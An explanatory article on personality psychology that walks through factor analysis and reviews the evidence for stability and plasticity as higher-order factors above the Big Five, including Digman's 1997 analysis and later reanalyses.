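# Stability and plasticity: two proposed factors between the Big Five and a general factor of personality

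## What are the Big Five, and what is a factor above them?

The Big Five are five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. People's scores on the five correlate with one another. Some psychologists explain these correlations by two even broader traits, which John Digman proposed in 1997 and named alpha and beta. Colin DeYoung and colleagues later renamed them stability and plasticity. Other psychologists put a single general factor above those two, and still others think that much of the correlation comes from the way people fill in questionnaires.

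### The five traits

In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert gathered the dictionary's English words for describing personality, starting from almost 18,000. They assumed that any important difference between people would have a word for it. Many of the words overlap. If friends call someone sociable, they will probably call that person gregarious too. Later researchers used factor analysis, a technique explained below, to group the overlapping words into five dimensions, the Big Five. Each is a continuous scale, and most people are near the middle.

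Noba's *Personality Traits*, an introductory textbook chapter, gives everyday examples of people who score high on each trait. A very extraverted person is the life of the party, an agreeable one forgives easily, and a conscientious one is never late for a date. Someone high in neuroticism worries all the time about little things, and someone high in openness enjoys seeing other people's unfamiliar haircuts and piercings. Many researchers call this last trait "openness/intellect" because it includes curiosity about ideas as well as taste. Many also reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability, so that the high end of every trait is the one most people would choose for themselves.

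Sources describe the correlations among the Big Five differently. Noba teaches students that the scores are mostly independent, so a person's score on one trait reveals very little about the other four. Musek (2024), who defends the general factor, calls the correlations substantial and "undeniable". Dang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, also call them substantial and included them in a reanalysis of 84 studies of students' grades. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a correlation can be too weak to predict much about an individual and still be clearly detectable in a large sample. If two traits correlate at .25, one predicts only about 6 percent of the variance in the other, but in a sample of thousands a correlation of that size is far too large to attribute to chance.

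### From correlations to factors

A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures go together across people. At 1, they rise together in a perfect linear relation. At 0, they have no linear relation, and at -1, one falls as the other rises in a perfect linear relation.

Navarro and Foxcroft, in *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, work through a Big Five questionnaire with 25 items, five for each trait. Their 250 respondents marked on a six-point scale how accurately statements such as "Make friends easily" and "Waste my time" described them. Twenty-five items yield 300 pairwise correlations, which nobody can take in by eye. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the whole table. It treats each answer as a sum:

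item = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the item depends on the factor, and it usually lies between -1 and 1. With several factors, the sum has one such term for each.

If two items depend on the same factor and share nothing else, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on that factor. uoepsy's *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, a set of statistics notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives an example of three items with loadings of .520, .415 and .854. Multiplying these in pairs gives .22, .44 and .35, which are the three correlations in its table. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 27 percent for the item that loads .520. The other 73 percent is specific to that item or is measurement error.

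In practice the software works in the opposite direction, starting from the correlations and searching for loadings that reproduce them. With only three items, a good fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can nearly always match three correlations. Ten items provide a stricter test, because a single factor has only ten loadings to match 45 correlations.

Navarro and Foxcroft chose five factors for the 25 personality items, which together accounted for 46 percent of the variance. This choice took some judgment, because one common rule for deciding how many factors to keep would have given four. All but one of the items loaded on the factor their designers intended. The exception was an openness item, "Spend time reflecting on things", which loaded weakly on another trait's factor.

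### Factors and scale scores

To score someone on agreeableness, Navarro and Foxcroft reverse the answer to "Am indifferent to the feelings of others" and average it with the other four answers. This scale score is calculated from the answers, whereas a factor is assumed, in the factor model, to cause them. uoepsy illustrates the difference by contrasting socioeconomic status, a composite of things like family income and parental education, with anxiety. Raising someone's status score does not increase their parents' education, but anxiety is presumably why a person agrees with "I am often on edge".

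(Software can also compute a "factor score", which weights each answer by how well it reflects the factor. That is an estimate of the factor and still not the factor itself. According to *Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (2026), plain sums are generally less reliable than factor scores but may hold up better when the model is wrong.)

The distinction matters because much of the evidence about broader traits starts from correlations between scale scores, which can be lower or higher than the correlations between the traits themselves. Random error lowers them, as *The Sum Score Model* explains. If two traits truly correlate .25, and a fifth of the variance in each scale is random error, the scales will correlate only .20. But the scales will correlate more strongly than the traits do if a respondent's flattering self-image affects both scores, or if an item on one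 scale also measures the other trait.

### Rotation

Different sets of loadings can fit the same table of correlations. With two factors, each item can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its loading on one factor along the horizontal axis and its loading on the other along the vertical. If the analyst turns the axes and leaves the points in place, the loadings change but the correlations that the model predicts do not. Analysts call this rotation, and they use it to find a position in which each item lies close to one axis and far from the other, because the resulting factors are easier to name.

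Orthogonal rotation keeps the axes at right angles, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Oblique rotation lets the angle change, so the factors may correlate. An example from uoepsy applies both methods to ten questions about tiredness. Before rotation, all ten load on one factor, and the second is hard to interpret. Orthogonal rotation produces a mental-fatigue factor and a physical-fatigue factor, but the question about an urge to rest loads on both, at .48 and .36. After oblique rotation, each question has only one large loading, and the two factors correlate at .50.

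When the analyst forced the factors to be uncorrelated, the overlap between mental and physical tiredness showed up in the items instead, and some of them now had to load on two factors. Much of the later argument about the Big Five is about a version of this choice, whether to let the traits correlate so that each item loads on one trait, or to keep the traits uncorrelated and accept items that load on more than one.

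Fit alone can't determine whether the factors are correlated. *A note on second-order EFA* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2026) points out that orthogonal and oblique solutions with the same number of factors fit the same data equally well. The usual argument for oblique rotation is that it allows factors to correlate but can still return a correlation of zero if they are unrelated. For this reason, Osborne (2015), in *What is Rotating in Exploratory Factor Analysis?*, sees no compelling reason to start from orthogonal rotation. When Navarro and Foxcroft used oblique rotation on their 25 items, one pair of personality factors correlated .31. Most statistical packages nevertheless default to orthogonal rotation, and Digman thought that the Big Five owed much of their reputation for independence to methods of this kind.

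### One level up

Oblique rotation produces a table of correlations among the factors, and an analyst can run a factor analysis on that table too. A factor found this way is called a second-order factor. Navruz, Capraro and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Higher-Order Factor Analysis Interpretation Strategies*, stress that this works only with correlated factors. After an orthogonal rotation, the correlations between different factors are all 0, so a second-order factor would have nothing to explain.

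The equation has the same form as before, with a trait where the item was:

trait = loading × metatrait + remainder

"Metatrait" is the usual word for a proposed trait one level above the Big Five. *The neuromodulator of exploration* (DeYoung, 2013) defines one metatrait, plasticity, as the variance that extraversion and openness/intellect share. If each of those two traits loads .5 on plasticity, their correlation is .5 × .5 = .25. Plasticity then accounts for .5², or 25%, of each trait's variance, and the other 75% is unrelated to it.

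The correlation between the two traits and the share of each trait's variance that plasticity accounts for are both .25 only because the loadings are equal. If the loadings were .4 and .6, the correlation would be .24, and plasticity would account for 16 percent of the variance in one trait and 36 percent in the other.

The correlation of .25 between two traits in the example is equally consistent with loadings of .4 and .625, or of .3 and .83. One correlation is not enough to determine two loadings, so an analyst has to assume that the loadings are equal or add other variables. This is less of a problem for stability, because the three traits that share it (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) provide three correlations for three loadings.

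A metatrait is even more weakly related to people's answers on individual items. If an item loads .7 on extraversion and extraversion loads .5 on plasticity, the item's loading on plasticity is .7 × .5 = .35, so plasticity accounts for about 12 percent of the item's variance. Navruz and colleagues call higher-order factors "abstractions of abstractions" and advise researchers to interpret them by returning to the measured items.

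### The three-level picture

The proposal has five traits at the bottom, two metatraits above them and, in some versions, one general factor at the top. The general factor of personality (GFP) is a single proposed factor on which the desirable end of all five traits loads. Musek places it above stability and plasticity, so a person high on it tends to be high on both. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel favour the idea but still call it contentious in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP* (2017).

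*The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* reports loadings for one set of Big Five scales, here with neuroticism reversed:

| Trait | Metatrait | Loading on the metatrait | Loading on one general dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Stability | .82 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | Stability | .75 | .66 |
| Agreeableness | Stability | .64 | .67 |
| Extraversion | Plasticity | .69 | .60 |
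| Openness | Plasticity | .85 | .26 |

These loadings are much higher than the .5 in the worked example, but most of the difference may come from the method. Principal component analysis summarises the scores without separating what the scales share from what is specific to each. Two scales that correlate .25 will each load .79 on their first principal component, against .5 on a common factor. The two components together covered about 60 percent of the variance in the five scales, but two components would cover 40 percent even if the scales were uncorrelated. The pattern of the loadings is more informative than their size. The traits fall into the two expected groups, while openness is only loosely related to the general dimension.

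A general factor at the top can also imply only a weak correlation between traits in different groups. If stability and plasticity each load .5 on the general factor, and every trait loads .5 on its own metatrait, extraversion and agreeableness would correlate .5 × .5 × .5 × .5, or about .06.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

The arithmetic so far is the same no matter why the traits correlate. Psychologists have offered three main reasons for the correlations, and all of them could be partly right.

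One possibility is that the broader traits are real. In that case, something about a person raises both extraversion and openness, for example, no matter who fills in the questionnaire or how it is worded.

Halo, a rater's overall good or bad impression of a person, also affects that rater's answers on every trait. This happens when people rate themselves as well as others. If halo gave each of the five scales a loading of .4, it would add .16 to all ten correlations among them, and there would appear to be a general factor even if no such trait existed. Adding the same amount to every correlation would not by itself sort the traits into two groups. In *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues therefore modelled halo alongside Digman's two factors. They found that halo was mainly unique to each rater, which is why researchers ask several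 people to rate the same person.

The third reason is the mixed item, a questionnaire item that reflects two traits at once and so makes their scales correlate. Several of the 25 items above may be mixed. "Make friends easily" counts towards extraversion, but kindness probably helps people make friends too. "Get angry easily" counts towards neuroticism, but it also suggests low agreeableness. Wording can have a similar effect. "Know how to captivate people" is an extraversion item and "Know how to comfort others" is an agreeableness item, but anyone who feels socially competent is likely to agree with both. Bäckström and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor*, trace such a factor to this kind of wording. Adding a second rater doesn't remove the effect of mixed items, because the second rater usually fills in the same questionnaire.

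## What did Digman find in 1997, and does his analysis hold up?

Digman (1997), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five*, ran a factor analysis on tables of correlations among the Big Five from 14 earlier studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults. Cheung (2013), in *Fixed- and random-effects meta-analytic structural equation modeling*, reports that the samples ranged from 70 to 1,040 people. Each table contains only ten correlations, so Digman's conclusions rest on 140 correlations in total.

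Few researchers expected to find a pattern in the correlations among the Big Five, because the methods that produced the five factors forced them to be uncorrelated, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack explains in the blog post *When personality psychologists are high* (Replication Index, 2019). But the scales psychologists then used to measure people did correlate. Digman was the first to examine those correlations systematically, and he reported that two higher-order factors were "clearly evident in all studies".

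### One of the 14 tables

Mike Cheung, a psychologist at the National University of Singapore, later put all 14 tables into a free statistics package. *metaSEM* (Cheung, 2024), his guide to the package, includes six of them. This table comes from a 1981 study by Digman and Takemoto-Chock, with a sample of 162. "Intellect" is Digman's name for openness.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion |
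|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .65 | | | |
| Emotional stability | .70 | .71 | | |
| Extraversion | -.26 | -.16 | .01 | |
| Intellect | -.03 | .24 | .11 | .66 |

Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability correlate with one another at .65 or more, and extraversion and intellect correlate at .66. The six correlations between traits from different groups average about zero.

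The loadings on the first factor, alpha, can be calculated from the correlations between traits, because each correlation is the product of the two traits' loadings. Agreeableness correlates .65 with conscientiousness and .70 with emotional stability, and those two correlate .71 with each other. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the square of agreeableness's loading, .65 × .70 / .71 = .64, so the loading is .80. Conscientiousness then loads .81 and emotional stability .87. Extraversion and intellect correlate .66 with each other but are almost unrelated to the alpha traits, so alpha cannot explain their correlation and they require a separate factor, beta.

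Of the six tables that Cheung prints, this is the only one in which every correlation within a group is higher than every correlation between the groups. Many of the exceptions in the other five involve emotional stability. In a 1993 study of 656 people by Yik and Bond, it correlated .49 with extraversion and .45 with conscientiousness. In Graziano and Ward's 1992 sample of 91, it correlated about equally with intellect (.36) and agreeableness (.35), and less with conscientiousness (.27).

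### Socialization and personal growth

Digman gave the two factors the provisional names alpha and beta. He interpreted alpha as socialization, or learning to live with others and meet their expectations. This may help explain why the three alpha traits go together, since someone who has learned to cooperate, keep promises and control their temper would probably score high on all of them. He interpreted beta as personal growth, which someone would show by seeking out new people and ideas.

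Digman also thought that many earlier personality theorists had described one or both factors. For example, David Bakan had contrasted communion, roughly a person's life as part of a group, with agency, the person's assertion of a separate self. Alpha corresponds to communion and beta to agency. *Toward a Model of Personality Competencies Underlying Social and Emotional Skills* credits Digman with starting a line of work that matches the two factors to pairs of concepts from very different traditions.

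The parallels are suggestive but weak evidence for what alpha and beta are. Theories of personality contain so many paired concepts that a researcher who already has two factors can probably find a pair that matches them.

### Testing the model

Digman then used confirmatory factor analysis to test the two-factor pattern. Unlike in an exploratory analysis, where every trait may load on every factor, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings must be zero. Digman set the loadings of extraversion and intellect on alpha to zero, along with those of the other three traits on beta. The software estimates the remaining loadings, and the researcher checks how closely the correlations they imply match the observed ones. Digman tested one model for children and adolescents and another for adults, with "generally excellent results".

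Cheung later pooled the 14 tables into one, covering 4,496 people, and fitted alpha and beta to it. The loadings on alpha were .56 for agreeableness, .61 for conscientiousness and .72 for emotional stability. The loadings on beta were .78 for extraversion and .55 for intellect, and the two factors correlated at .36. The predicted correlation between an alpha trait and a beta trait is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the factors. For agreeableness and extraversion, that is .56 × .78 × .36, or about .16.

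| Pair of traits | Pooled correlation | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .36 | .34 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | .39 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | .42 | .44 |
| Extraversion, intellect | .42 | .43 |
| Agreeableness, extraversion | .10 | .16 |
| Agreeableness, intellect | .09 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | .14 | .17 |
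| Conscientiousness, intellect | .14 | .12 |
| Emotional stability, extraversion | .24 | .20 |
| Emotional stability, intellect | .14 | .14 |

Most of the predictions are close, and the largest error is .06. The model still fails the traditional chi-square test of fit, with a value of 65.5 when anything above 9.5 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. But chi-square grows with sample size. With the same errors in a sample of 162 people, it would have been only about 2, and the model would have passed.

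Researchers therefore also report fit indices that depend less on sample size. SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between a predicted and an observed correlation. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures the misfit beyond what chance would produce, adjusted for the number of people and for how many correlations the model had left to predict. CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model with a baseline in which all the traits are uncorrelated, and it reaches 1 when the model has no misfit beyond chance. *Self-Transcendent Emotions and Their Social Effects*, a study of awe and similar feelings, uses typical cutoffs: CFI above .95, RMSEA below .10 and SRMR below .08, though many researchers want a lower RMSEA. Cheung's model has a CFI of .98, an RMSEA of .06 and an SRMR of .03, so it meets all three cutoffs.

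These good figures, though, describe an average of studies that differ greatly. Before fitting alpha and beta, Cheung tested whether all 14 tables could be samples from a single population with one set of correlations, and found that they could not (CFI = .68, RMSEA = .18). Cheung therefore warns readers to treat the good fit of the two-factor model with caution.

### The 2005 reanalysis

In *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, Mutch (2005) set out problems in Digman's analyses and refitted the two-factor model to the same 14 tables with more suitable methods. The model produced improper solutions, poor fit or both for almost all of the tables. Mutch concluded that there were "serious doubts about the veracity" of Digman's model.

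An improper solution contains an impossible number. Suppose the software estimates that extraversion loads 1.1 on beta. Beta would then explain 1.1², or 121 percent, of the variance in extraversion, leaving minus 21 percent unexplained. Such a result can mean that the model is wrong, but a correct model can also produce one when the sample is small, because a few correlations that are off by .1 can push a high loading past 1. Several of Digman's samples were small enough for this to happen easily.

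Poor fit is harder to excuse. The alpha traits all correlate positively with one another, and so do the two beta traits, so all five loadings are positive. Each of the six correlations between an alpha trait and a beta trait is then the product of their loadings and the correlation between alpha and beta, so all six must have the same sign as that correlation. But in the first of Digman's tables, from a sample of 102, agreeableness correlates -.48 with extraversion while emotional stability correlates .41 with intellect. Chance would typically move a correlation by about .1 in a sample of that size, so it is very unlikely to explain both. The 1981 table has a milder version of the same conflict, with correlations of -.26 between agreeableness and extraversion and .24 between conscientiousness and intellect.

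Digman's report of the original tests has also been criticized. On Replication Index, Schimmack calls some of Digman's model results "false" and says they could not be reproduced, citing the paper by Anusic and colleagues. Schimmack co-wrote that paper and is a critic of the metatraits, so it is not independent support. But Mutch's reanalysis does give independent reason to distrust the description "generally excellent".

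The results for the younger samples look especially doubtful. *R Documentation's Factor Correlation Matrices of Big Five Model from Digman (1997)*, the help page for the data in Cheung's package, includes code that fits the same two factors to the pooled child and adolescent samples and to the pooled adult samples. According to a comment in the code, the estimates for the younger participants "are problematic".

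### A factor with only two traits

Part of the trouble comes from trying to find two factors in five traits. The model has six unknowns: the five loadings and the correlation between alpha and beta. The ten correlations among the traits should be enough to estimate these, with four to spare for testing, but the information is unevenly spread. Beta has only two traits, so only one correlation (.42 in the pooled table) is between traits that both belong to beta.

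If alpha and beta are uncorrelated, the model predicts zero for all six correlations between the groups, whatever beta's two loadings are, so nothing else in the table can help determine those loadings. The usual choice is to set them equal, at .65 each, and no result in the table could show this to be wrong.

If the model allows alpha and beta to correlate, the correlations between the two groups of traits help to estimate beta's loadings. If extraversion loads twice as high on beta as intellect does, its correlation with each alpha trait (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) should be twice as strong as intellect's. Each alpha trait therefore gives a separate estimate of the ratio between beta's two loadings, and the correlation between extraversion and intellect gives the product of those loadings.

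The three estimates from the pooled table differ. Emotional stability correlates .24 with extraversion and .14 with intellect, which implies loadings of .87 and .49 respectively. The correlations with agreeableness imply loadings of .69 and .62, and those with conscientiousness imply .64 and .67, with intellect slightly higher. The software's estimates of .78 and .55 fall between these values and depend heavily on emotional stability.

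Whether extraversion or intellect loads more highly on beta also depends on how the analyst averages the studies. Cheung computed a second set of averages, allowing each study to have its own true correlations. With these, agreeableness implies a loading of .47 for extraversion and .92 for intellect. Conscientiousness also implies a much higher loading for intellect, while emotional stability still implies a higher one for extraversion. The data therefore don't reliably show which trait is the better marker of beta.

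The 1981 table gives worse results, even though the two groups are clear in it. Agreeableness correlates -.26 with extraversion and -.03 with intellect, a ratio of almost nine to one, which would require extraversion to load 2.4 on beta. Emotional stability's correlations with the same two traits would require intellect to load 2.7. Conscientiousness correlates negatively with extraversion and positively with intellect, which no pair of positive loadings can produce. The two groups are almost unrelated on average, so beta's loadings depend on a few small, erratic correlations. Researchers should therefore expect some improper solutions from five-trait tables even if beta is a real trait, and Mutch's count of failures somewhat overstates the case against it.

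Letting alpha and beta correlate creates another problem. If halo produces some of that correlation, it also affects the ratios that separate beta's loadings. Extraversion might then appear to load higher than intellect only because the extraversion items were more flattering.

Adding variables is a better remedy. With several narrower measures each of extraversion and intellect, or with ratings by several people, beta no longer depends on a single correlation. Digman had only the five trait totals from each study.

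### How much of the pattern is left?

DeYoung, who renamed the factors stability and plasticity, concedes that Digman's analyses were flawed but argues that better ones still find the pattern. The 14 tables offer some support for this. In Cheung's second set of averages, the four correlations within Digman's groups range from .39 to .44, while the six between the groups range from .05 to .23. An average over 14 studies is much less vulnerable to chance than a single sample of 91 or 102.

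The stronger claim that alpha and beta account for the correlations in each study does not hold up. The true correlations seem to vary widely between studies. Cheung estimates that real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, make up 77 to 93 percent of the variation in each of the ten correlations. The correlation between agreeableness and extraversion averages .05, but the estimated spread implies true values from about -.37 in some studies to .47 in others. For extraversion and intellect, the corresponding range is about .24 to .64, so that correlation is positive in nearly all studies.

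The 14 studies used various questionnaires, which may explain much of this. A questionnaire that measures extraversion mostly by assertiveness would probably make extraverts look less agreeable than one that measures it by warmth. If so, the choice of items strongly affects the correlations Digman analysed. Averaging the studies would even out such differences, but it would not remove a bias that most of the questionnaires share.

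Replication Index reports that Schimmack and colleagues had problems identifying alpha in some data sets when they built a model that included both of Digman's factors and halo. Schimmack adds that alpha could not be identified when they modelled the Big Five as factors instead of using scale scores. One might expect beta to be harder to recover, because it has too few traits. Alpha's three traits make its loadings easier to calculate, but that doesn't help if the correlations among those traits come largely from the scales.

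## What are stability and plasticity supposed to be?

DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) gave the two factors their current names in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*. They describe stability as the tendency to keep one's emotions, relationships and goals steady, and plasticity as the tendency to explore and adapt to what is new.

DeYoung and colleagues objected to Digman's terms, socialization and personal growth, because both describe outcomes. If some children are easier to socialize than others, the trait is whatever makes them so. They also thought that the factors appear too early in life to be products of upbringing. Earlier research had put the heritability of the Big Five at about .40 to .50. In a 1999 study by Abe and Izard, the facial expressions of 18-month-olds predicted how their parents rated them at three and a half. Negative expressions predicted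 emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness, while strong positive expressions predicted extraversion and openness.

The heritability figures are weak support, because they apply to each trait separately and do not show that the same genes affect several traits. The infant study is more relevant, since the two kinds of expression predicted Digman's two groups of traits.

### Where the names come from

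The words "stability" and "plasticity" come from work on artificial neural networks. In 1987 Stephen Grossberg observed that a network that had learned to sort objects reliably often broke down when a new object combined features of two familiar kinds. He concluded that a network needs one part to preserve the categories it has learned and another to adjust them. DeYoung and colleagues argued that people face the same two demands. They also drew on Peterson's theory that myths and religions portray life as a balance of order and chaos. That theory offers at best an analogy, and it gives no reason to expect the Big Five traits to form two groups.

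Stability is the opposite of instability and plasticity is the opposite of rigidity, so a person can be high or low in both, even though the names sound like opposites. Someone high in both might stay calm while adapting to a new job, and someone low in both might be miserable in an old job but unable to leave it. DeYoung and colleagues predicted a positive correlation between the two because they expected each to support the other. They reasoned that someone with secure relationships is freer to explore, and that someone who adapts well is less likely to be upset by change.

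### Cybernetic Big Five theory

*Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2015) built these ideas into a general theory of personality. Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals and adapt as they go. A thermostat is a simple example, because it turns on the heating when a room's temperature falls below a target.

A person has many goals and can change them. A student might have the goal of becoming a nurse, the interpretation "I am good with patients" of their present situation, and the strategy of studying every evening. DeYoung calls these goals, interpretations and strategies characteristic adaptations, because they are specific to a person's circumstances. Traits are differences in how the underlying mechanisms are set, and they would show up whatever the student had chosen to study.

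Such a system can fail in two ways. An impulse may disrupt a goal that is still worth pursuing, as when the student quits after one bad exam. Or the goal may stop making sense, and the student may be unable to think of another. Stability protects against the first failure and plasticity against the second. The theory gives each of the Big Five a narrower job:

| Trait | Proposed function |
|---|---|
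| Stability | Protecting goals, interpretations and strategies from disruption by impulses |
| Neuroticism (low in stable people) | Defending against uncertainty, threat and punishment |
| Agreeableness | Cooperating and coordinating goals with other people |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption |
| Plasticity | Creating new goals, interpretations and strategies |
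| Extraversion | Exploring through action and pursuing specific rewards |
| Openness/intellect | Exploring through thought and engaging with information |

The functions of the two plasticity traits fit together well because both are kinds of exploration. Conscientiousness is also close to the definition of stability, but agreeableness fits it less well. Coordinating with others may protect a person's goals by preventing conflict, but it can also disrupt them, as when the student skips an evening's work to help a friend. The theory needs another reason why people who are good at one kind of stability tend to be good at the others, and DeYoung's main candidate is a shared cause in the brain.

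### Serotonin and dopamine

Serotonin and dopamine are chemicals that affect signalling across large areas of the brain. In 2002 DeYoung and colleagues proposed that differences in serotonin function contribute to stability and that differences in dopamine function contribute to plasticity. They allowed that other systems may matter too.

Their case for serotonin came mostly from people with very low stability. Researchers had found low levels of 5-HIAA, which the body produces when it breaks down serotonin, in the spinal fluid of aggressive children, people with poor impulse control and violent repeat offenders. Drugs that boost serotonin relieve depression and anxiety. Tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, had reduced aggression in very aggressive psychiatric patients. Together, these findings relate to all three stability traits. But violent offenders are usually both disagreeable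 and impulsive, so we can't tell from their low serotonin whether serotonin affects one of the traits or all of them.

Dopamine is involved in pursuing rewards and responding to novelty, which fits extraversion. The evidence linking it to openness was less direct. Peterson's group had found that both extraverts and open people show less latent inhibition, the tendency to ignore things that earlier proved irrelevant, and other researchers had linked reduced latent inhibition to dopamine. DeYoung and colleagues suggested that dopamine pathways to different parts of the brain might lead extraverts to explore by acting and open people to explore by rethinking things.

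All this was an interpretation of other people's research. *More Madness than Genius* (2022), another of Schimmack's posts on Replication Index, points out that the 2002 study measured neither chemical.

In a 2019 study in *Psychological Science*, Wright and colleagues measured the prolactin response, a marker of serotonin function. To test this response, researchers give people a drug that acts on serotonin and record how much the hormone prolactin rises in the blood. Wright and colleagues modelled stability as a factor and reported that it was related to the marker.

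They also published the correlations in their data, so Schimmack could fit other models, as Replication Index describes. In one, the Big Five were independent factors and some measures loaded on more than one of them. In this model, only conscientiousness was significantly related to the marker. The relation with agreeableness was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = .089), and the relation with neuroticism was weaker still (p = .474). When Schimmack added a direct path between conscientiousness and the marker to the original model, stability was no longer significantly related to the marker.

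If serotonin is related to the three traits only through stability, each trait's correlation with the serotonin marker should be proportional to its loading on stability. Emotional stability had the highest loading when Cheung pooled Digman's tables, so it should have the strongest link to the marker, but in Schimmack's model it had the weakest. Chance could easily reorder such small correlations, though, and a nonsignificant result for emotional stability does not show that it is unrelated to the marker. Schimmack calls the study inconclusive by itself.

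The size of the effect is a bigger problem for the serotonin hypothesis. By Schimmack's estimates, whatever the marker measures would produce a correlation of only .19 × .10, or about .02, between agreeableness and conscientiousness. A hormone test is a crude measure of the brain, so the true figure could be higher. If the marker correlates only .5 with real serotonin function, both numbers would double and their product would rise to about .08. The pooled correlation between these traits in Digman's tables was .36, so even then serotonin would explain less than a quarter of it.

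Later evidence fits DeYoung's theory better for dopamine than for serotonin. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) includes a table of biological findings for each of the Big Five. Dopamine appears under both extraversion and openness, as the theory predicts, but serotonin appears only under neuroticism.

### Do stable people conform?

The 2002 paper by DeYoung and colleagues tested one prediction about people's reports of their own behaviour. If stability helps people meet social expectations and plasticity draws them towards new ideas, the people who conform most should be stable but rigid. The paper's subtitle comes from Nietzsche, who wondered whether there are "neuroses of health".

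They recruited 245 university students and 222 other people from the area around the University of Toronto. Everyone rated themselves on a list of Big Five adjectives, and the students also completed a longer personality inventory. To measure conformity, the researchers used two scales that ask about common misdeeds such as lying, gossiping, cheating and littering. People who denied these things counted as conforming. The results were:

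| | Students | Community sample |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of stability on conformity | .98 | .69 |
| Effect of plasticity on conformity | -.48 | -.42 |
| Correlation between stability and plasticity | .45 | .53 |
| Variance in conformity explained | 76% | 34% |

An effect of .98 means that, for two equally plastic people, the model predicts that the one who is a standard deviation higher in stability will score .98 standard deviations higher in conformity. Among the students, the effect of plasticity was not quite significant on the usual two-tailed test (p = .067). DeYoung and colleagues argued for a one-tailed test because they had predicted the effect's direction, and on that test it was significant.

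Among the students, the first conformity scale correlated about equally with agreeableness (.33), conscientiousness (.33) and emotional stability (.36). If stability were a common cause of the three traits, it would produce this pattern, but flattering self-description would produce much the same one. Psychologists designed both conformity scales to catch people who exaggerate their virtues, and one is called the Lie scale. Someone who claims never to gossip may also claim to be kind, reliable and calm.

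DeYoung and colleagues anticipated this objection and cited studies in which correcting personality scores for such scales lowered the agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings. If the scales measured only exaggeration, the correction should have raised it. They also cited experiments in which high scorers were more responsive to social expectations. This is good evidence that the scales measure more than exaggeration, but not that they measure conformity. People may refrain from lying because others disapprove of it or because they themselves believe it is wrong. In the longer inventory, the narrow trait most closely related to the first scale was straightforwardness, at .54, which suggests that honesty accounts for part of the result.

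The negative effect of plasticity is more fragile. Neither extraversion nor openness had much correlation with the conformity scales before the researchers controlled for stability. Of the 12 correlations across both samples, the strongest was -.13. The overall correlation between plasticity and conformity that the model implies is the direct effect of plasticity plus an indirect part, which is the correlation between stability and plasticity multiplied by the effect of stability:

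students: -.48 + (.45 × .98) = -.04

community sample: -.42 + (.53 × .69) = -.05

On average, then, plastic people conformed about as much as anyone else. The negative effect appears only in comparisons of equally stable people, so it depends on the positive correlation between stability and plasticity. The 2002 paper had treated that correlation as a successful prediction, but by 2015 DeYoung attributed it to rater bias, in a passage quoted in Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020). *Are the metatraits fact or artifact* (DeYoung, Tai and colleagues, 2026) found that the two metatraits were not consistently correlated after controlling for several kinds of bias.

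If stability and plasticity are unrelated, one might expect the effect of plasticity to shrink to the overall figures of -.04 and -.05. But halo could also have hidden a real negative effect by raising scores on extraversion, openness and the conformity scales. When Schimmack refitted the student data with a separate factor for response bias, the estimated effect of plasticity was -.06 (95 percent confidence interval from -.39 to .26). This estimate is not evidence for the effect, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

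In the same refitted model, the effect of stability on conformity was too high, at 1.12. On Replication Index, Schimmack attributes this to the assumption that agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability affect conformity only through what they share. When Schimmack let each trait have its own effect, with stability acting through the traits, the total effect of stability fell to .61, or 37 percent of the variance in conformity (the post gives 27 percent, apparently a mistake in squaring .61). Stability still has a considerable effect in this model, but so do the parts of the three traits that are unrelated to it.

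### Reasoning, the environment and Alzheimer's disease

If stability and plasticity are different, they should relate differently to other variables. Kretzschmar, Spengler and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*, combined data from several German studies to look at reasoning ability. In the first analysis, of 682 students, plasticity was related to verbal reasoning, but stability was not related to any kind of reasoning.

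The result for plasticity came almost entirely from openness. Open students were better at verbal reasoning, while extraverted students were slightly worse. Across all the comparisons, including those with narrower traits, correlations reached .33 for openness and -.21 for extraversion. A plasticity score adds the two traits, so their opposing correlations partly cancel out. Openness is probably related to verbal reasoning through something it doesn't share with extraversion.

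The second analysis, of 413 people, used a shorter personality questionnaire and a more thorough intelligence test. This time, Kretzschmar and colleagues found that stability was weakly related to general intelligence, memory and numerical ability. Plasticity was again most closely related to verbal reasoning. The two metatraits were therefore related differently to cognitive abilities in both data sets, but exactly how they differed depended on the tests.

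Some other outcomes don't fit stability. A 2010 study by another of Peterson's students found that people were more concerned about the environment if they were more agreeable, more conscientious or more neurotic. Stability can't explain all three results, because it should make people more agreeable and conscientious but less neurotic.

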